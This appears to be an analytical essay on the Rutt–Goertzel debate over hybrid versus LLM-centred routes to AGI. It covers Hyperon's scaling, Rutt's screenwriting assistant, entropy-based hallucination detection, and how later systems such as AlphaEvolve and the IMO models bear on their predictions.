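Rutt also had in mind a design that needed neither an LLM nor a metagraph at the centre. For 23 years he had been interested in networks with far more loops than the recurrent networks that came before transformers. He proposed to train them by evolution. About two years earlier, he had started a small benchmark with a heavily looped network made of very simple parts, but he put it aside.

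The usual training method, backpropagation, traces an error backwards through the network to work out how each connection should change. In a looped network, it has to go back through every turn of the loop. If the signal shrinks by 10% each turn, only about 0.003% of it is left after 100 turns. If it grows by 10% each turn, it reaches nearly 14,000 times its original size. Evolution avoids this problem because it only requires running each network and measuring how well it performs.

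The drawback of evolving networks is that each trial gives little information. Backpropagation can compute a change for each of a billion connections after a single example, while an evolutionary trial gives one score for the whole network. Rutt thought cheap computing made the idea worth another look, and he may be right, but he had no results showing it would work at a large scale.

Goertzel largely agreed with him. He thought that transformers had given up a lot of recurrence to make training on huge amounts of data possible, and that putting some back was the most obvious way to get better abstractions. He suggested training the resulting networks with evolution or predictive coding, in which each part of a network learns from its own local errors. He considered this a plausible route to AGI and said he would fund a team to explore it if he were a billionaire.

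But for his own project, Hyperon, Goertzel preferred to evolve programs. Evolutionary methods often use crossover, which combines parts of two good candidates. A piece of a program that does a complete job, such as sorting a list, can still do it after being moved into another program. Two neural networks may have the same skill in different places, so joining half of one to half of the other can easily duplicate one skill and lose another. Goertzel therefore expected crossover to work better in Hyperon than on neural networks, which would give evolution, Rutt's favourite method, a place in Goertzel's system.

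### The thousand machines

Rutt's most practical contribution was about hardware. He recalled telling the OpenCog developers years earlier that they needed a design that could spread over many computers, and that they had dismissed the idea. He remembered that the old Atomspace could run on perhaps five machines, with a lot of effort. Goertzel said that the need for scale and the old system's awkwardness had persuaded the team to start from scratch with Hyperon. Linas Vepstas, a veteran developer, was still not convinced. By Rutt's account, he thought anything you couldn't do on one very large machine wasn't worth doing.

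Rutt reminded Goertzel that they had once guessed the approach would need about 1,000 machines, with a plausible range of 200 to 20,000. He asked whether anyone had run the new Atomspace on a thousand. Goertzel said they hadn't tried, but he believed it would work because the store was built on two standard databases, MongoDB and Redis, and should scale as well as they do. Rutt pointed out that they would still have to coordinate programs across all those machines.

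The largest test that Goertzel and colleagues describe used five servers and 300 million Atoms, and they found the response times encouraging. Storage is probably the easier part of scaling up to a thousand machines, which would be 200 times as many. Fetching a fact from another computer can take thousands of times as long as reading it from local memory, and a chain of reasoning may jump between distant parts of the store at every step. Ordinary databases keep recently used or neighbouring items nearby. The developers say this works badly for Hyperon, so they planned a local store with its own rules about what to keep nearby.

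To explain the lack of results, Goertzel again pointed to early neural networks. In the 1990s he taught students about networks of around 30 nodes that took three hours to train, and nobody could have judged from those what the method would do on modern hardware. That's a fair reason not to dismiss Hyperon, but plenty of other ideas also performed badly on small computers and never improved. A more useful test would be whether Hyperon solves harder problems as it goes from 5 machines to 50 and then 500. If it does, that would be good evidence for the design well before it reached a thousand machines.

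In October 2023 the developers described the system as pre-alpha and said it lacked many aspects of general intelligence found in ordinary one-year-olds. They hoped to release an alpha version around the end of March 2024, and were considering demonstrations such as a Minecraft assistant and a rewritable memory for LLMs. A sister company was already using parts of Hyperon to analyse the genes of long-lived fruit flies. These are sensible uses for a knowledge store, but they don't test whether it can be the centre of a general intelligence. Nearly two years later, *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025), a paper for that August's AGI conference in Reykjavik, still presented the system as "a practical path" to AGI.

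## Practical evidence: Rutt's own software and later AI systems

While Goertzel's team worked on Hyperon, Rutt was developing something much simpler, the screenwriting assistant he had mentioned to Greenberg. Screenwriters had told him that the first full draft is the hardest part and takes three months to a year. He wanted to cut that to a few days and brought in a professional screenwriter to advise him.

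### From one sentence to a script

Rutt ran the prototype live during the Clearer Thinking interview. The whole process, as he described it, went like this:

1. The writer types a hint. Rutt's was about a 19-year-old man and a married woman of 39 who have an affair, until her husband kills them both.
2. The program asks GPT-3.5 to make up a film from the hint and gets back a synopsis.
3. It sends the synopsis back to the LLM and asks for 16 scenes, each with a title and a short description.
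4. The writer edits a scene's description, has the LLM expand it, and edits the longer version.
5. The LLM turns that into dialogue and action. A writer who dislikes the result can change the text from an earlier step and run it again.

Only the first three steps worked at that point. Rutt also planned to give each character scores out of ten for five standard personality traits, and an emotional state that the software would update from scene to scene. He expected that raising a character's anxiety would change the dialogue. He had already used GPT to invent a character from a set of scores.

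The demonstration showed why he wanted a person to edit each stage. After the discovery of the bodies, the list of scenes continued with "sense of sadness" and "poignant conclusion", and then "forbidden love", even though both lovers were already dead.

By November, people in the film industry had told Rutt that the scripts were about as good as a journeyman screenwriter's first draft. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*, an interview from about 20 March 2024, he said he had just finished the project. The program worked with 11 different LLMs. He estimated that a person could use it to write the script for a two-hour film in about 20 hours, instead of perhaps 500 by hand, and he rated the quality as the low end of journeyman work. With no person involved, the program produced a dull script.

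Twenty hours fits Rutt's original hope of a few days. But these are his own estimates, and a blind comparison with human first drafts would have been more convincing.

Rutt told Goertzel that he used to look for a way to program around each of an LLM's limitations. The work had led him to ask first whether the LLM could solve the problem itself, given the right series of prompts, and often it could. For example, Rutt estimated that GPT-3.5 drifted off the subject after about 500 words, while a two-hour script runs to 20,000 or more. The LLM can write a synopsis for all the scenes to follow, and the code only has to keep track of which piece comes next.

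So the program is decent evidence that outer software helps. It provides little evidence about the symbolic and evolutionary AI that Rutt wanted to add next, because it used neither. The planned table of emotions would have come closest, but a table of numbers is very different from a logic engine.

### Ten guests and fifty answers

Rutt also tested how often LLMs make things up. He first asked them for his own biography, because he was just famous enough for them to have heard of him. Early on, they invented about 70% of it, including his college, his home town and the companies he had worked for. He then switched to the question about his ten best-known guests, and GPT-4 got nine or ten right. Google's Bard got none, as he reported on The Jim Rutt Show in November 2023.

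Greenberg tried the question on his own podcast and got five real guests and five wrong names, including a couple of people he had been planning to invite. Ten names are too few to rank similar models, but a difference between zero and nine is hard to attribute to luck. The result was also soon out of date, since less than two years later a Google model performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

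In January 2023, Rutt had started a paper on catching invented answers by brute force. His idea was to ask the same question 50 times and see how much the answers vary. The usual measure of variation is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs that gave a particular answer, and the sum covers all the different answers. Suppose the question is where Rutt went to college. If the model answers MIT, which is correct, in 48 runs and Harvard in two, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If its answers are split evenly among ten colleges, the entropy is 3.3 bits, and the model is probably guessing.

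Rutt dropped the paper to work on the script program. Goertzel had come up with much the same method, except that he had the LLM rephrase the question many times. He didn't publish either, because he found collecting the statistics boring and thought the technique might be obsolete within six months.

Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) did this work in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They grouped answers by meaning before measuring entropy, so that "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" counted as the same answer. When one correct and one incorrect answer were chosen at random, the incorrect one had the higher entropy about 79% of the time, compared with 69% without the grouping. The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the training text gives the wrong college for Rutt, all 50 runs may repeat the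 error.

Goertzel expected developers to get rid of most invented answers without any big change in design, perhaps by looking for patterns of network activity that signal them. He didn't think this would bring AGI closer, because people tell fact from invention by reflecting on their own thoughts. Rutt had less confidence in people's ability to do this, and pointed out that honest eyewitnesses make up a great deal.

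### The limits they named in November 2023

Goertzel told Rutt that LLMs had two main limits: they couldn't sustain the long chains of reasoning that an original science paper requires, and they couldn't make art that isn't banal. Rutt said that they had no deep judgement and couldn't drive a car or control a robot. Both thought LLMs couldn't do original science, and Rutt's team had ruled out writing scientific papers with its software.

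Goertzel argued that interesting research takes several leaps in a row, each surprising to experts. A system that blends what the field already knows might make one by chance, but is unlikely to make several in a row. He had tried GPT-4 on an obscure idea of his own, a way of taking the directional derivative of a data structure. It correctly worked out which of the usual rules of calculus still applied. But its first attempt at a second derivative was poor, and it didn't identify the problem until Goertzel explained it. He thought GPT-6 might be able to write an average master's thesis.

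He predicted only that the next few versions would not get past his two limits. But he blamed those limits on the way LLMs work, and if he was right, they would be much harder to fix.

In mathematics, AI has clearly passed the limit on original work. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. One consequence of the conjecture concerns dividing party guests between two rooms to separate as many feuding pairs as possible. A known fast method always separates at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means no fast method can do it unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.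 This is the kind of leap Goertzel had in mind, and it is part of a long chain of reasoning.

An AI can evidently settle a famous conjecture, but progress on ordinary research is more uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (November 2026) estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

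Rutt's doubts about judgement have held up better. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least that well, getting about 55 pairs right, roughly 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

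Rutt blamed the lack of judgement on the feed-forward network. That explanation looks doubtful now, since models that reason in writing have a loop, in that they read back their own text, and still do badly on *TASTE*. A more likely cause is that there is no quick way to grade the answers. A computer can check a proof, so a developer can reward a model for thousands of correct ones, but it may take years to find out which of two research proposals was better. Goertzel had run into the same difficulty with his second derivative, where no simple test can show which definition will lead to interesting theorems.

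Art has this problem too, though the evidence is thinner. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, but those stories also resembled each other more. This fits Rutt's impression that an LLM's natural output is close to the average of its training text, and that clever prompts can move it some way from there. The study is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

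Rutt said in February 2026 that Waymo's cars were about five times better than people at driving, at least in areas the company has mapped in detail. But a Waymo car is a system trained to drive, so it doesn't contradict what he said about LLMs. Robots are a closer test of that claim. In March 2024, one of Rutt's favourite tests for AGI was Steve Wozniak's, which asks a robot to make coffee in a random American kitchen. He said AI was nowhere near passing. A year later, the company Physical Intelligence described in *π0.5* (2025) a robot controller, built from a model trained on images and text, that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. Tidying is a different task from making coffee, but the model controlling the robot contained a language model.

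### Is the network or the software doing the work?

The AI systems of 2026 contain more than a text predictor. Developers train them with reinforcement learning and let them reason in writing. Developers also give them saved notes, computers to run code on and proof checkers such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof. Often several copies work together. Rutt claimed that a language model needs such additions, so it matters which of them account for the systems' abilities.

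Marcus (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that he believes AGI is achievable but doesn't think LLMs will get us there. He also thinks hybrids have already won. In another essay that year, *How o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that leading models had begun to write and run Python code, which is symbolic software. Pachocki's rival interpretation is that the intelligence comes from the trained network and the other techniques harness it.

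Results with and without tools help to separate the two. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, xAI reported in July 2025 that Grok 4 scored 25.4% by itself and 38.6% with tools. A version that ran several agents in parallel reached 44.4%. The additions raised the score a lot, but the model alone achieved more than half of the best score. The tools also included web search, so some of the gain may have come from looking up facts rather than from reasoning with symbols.

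The International Mathematical Olympiad is a cleaner comparison, because web search helps little there. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combine neural networks with formal proof. After people translated the problems into formal language, the systems solved four of the six and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, an advanced version of DeepMind's Gemini worked in ordinary English within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. It solved five problems and scored 35, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score without tools.

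The problems differ from year to year, and seven points isn't a huge gap. Still, Marcus's reading implies that the formal system should have the advantage in mathematics, and the model that wrote in English did better. A model doesn't seem to need a symbolic program while it answers to carry out long chains of reasoning.

Such a program may have helped earlier, during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes in unusual detail how this can work. The researchers had a network attempt mathematics and programming problems, and ordinary code marked its answers by comparing the final number with the correct one or running the program on test cases. The network's score on a well-known American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem. Rutt uses the same repeated asking to catch invented answers rather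 than to pick one. Marcus could fairly call the training setup a hybrid, although the code only marked the answers and the network learned to solve the problems.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to Rutt's 2023 forecast that LLMs and evolutionary AI would work in the same loop. An LLM suggests changes to a program. Other software runs and scores each new version, keeps the best ones and gives them to the LLM as examples for its next attempt. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best for this case was 49, using a method from 1969.

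Novikov's team also tested the system with parts removed. It did worse without evolution and with only a smaller LLM. In this kind of search, then, Rutt was right that combining a language model with evolution works better than using the language model alone, though a better language model also helps. But AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score every candidate, so it would not help in choosing between two research proposals.

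### Rutt's later statements

In March 2024, Rutt guessed that AGI was 10 to 20 years away. He had heard estimates of three to five years and doubted them. In *EP 332 Worldviews*, from February 2026, he said that AGI and superintelligence might become the third great transition in human history, after language and science. He didn't return to the question of whether AGI needs a hybrid system in either the March 2024 interview or his February 2026 conversation with Bach.

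He did tell Bach that LLMs are still static. Chatbots remember a conversation through what he called small cheats on the side, while online learning, or learning while in use, remains a challenge. He suggested that online learning might even be what separates intelligent systems from unintelligent ones, although a few minutes earlier he had called Waymo's cars highly intelligent. Bach had replied that the cars learn in batches from recorded data and pick up no new skills on the road. They can still be excellent drivers, because the company can collect the data and retrain them before they go out. The lack of online learning could matter much more for an AGI, which would also have to cope with tasks that nobody had prepared it for.
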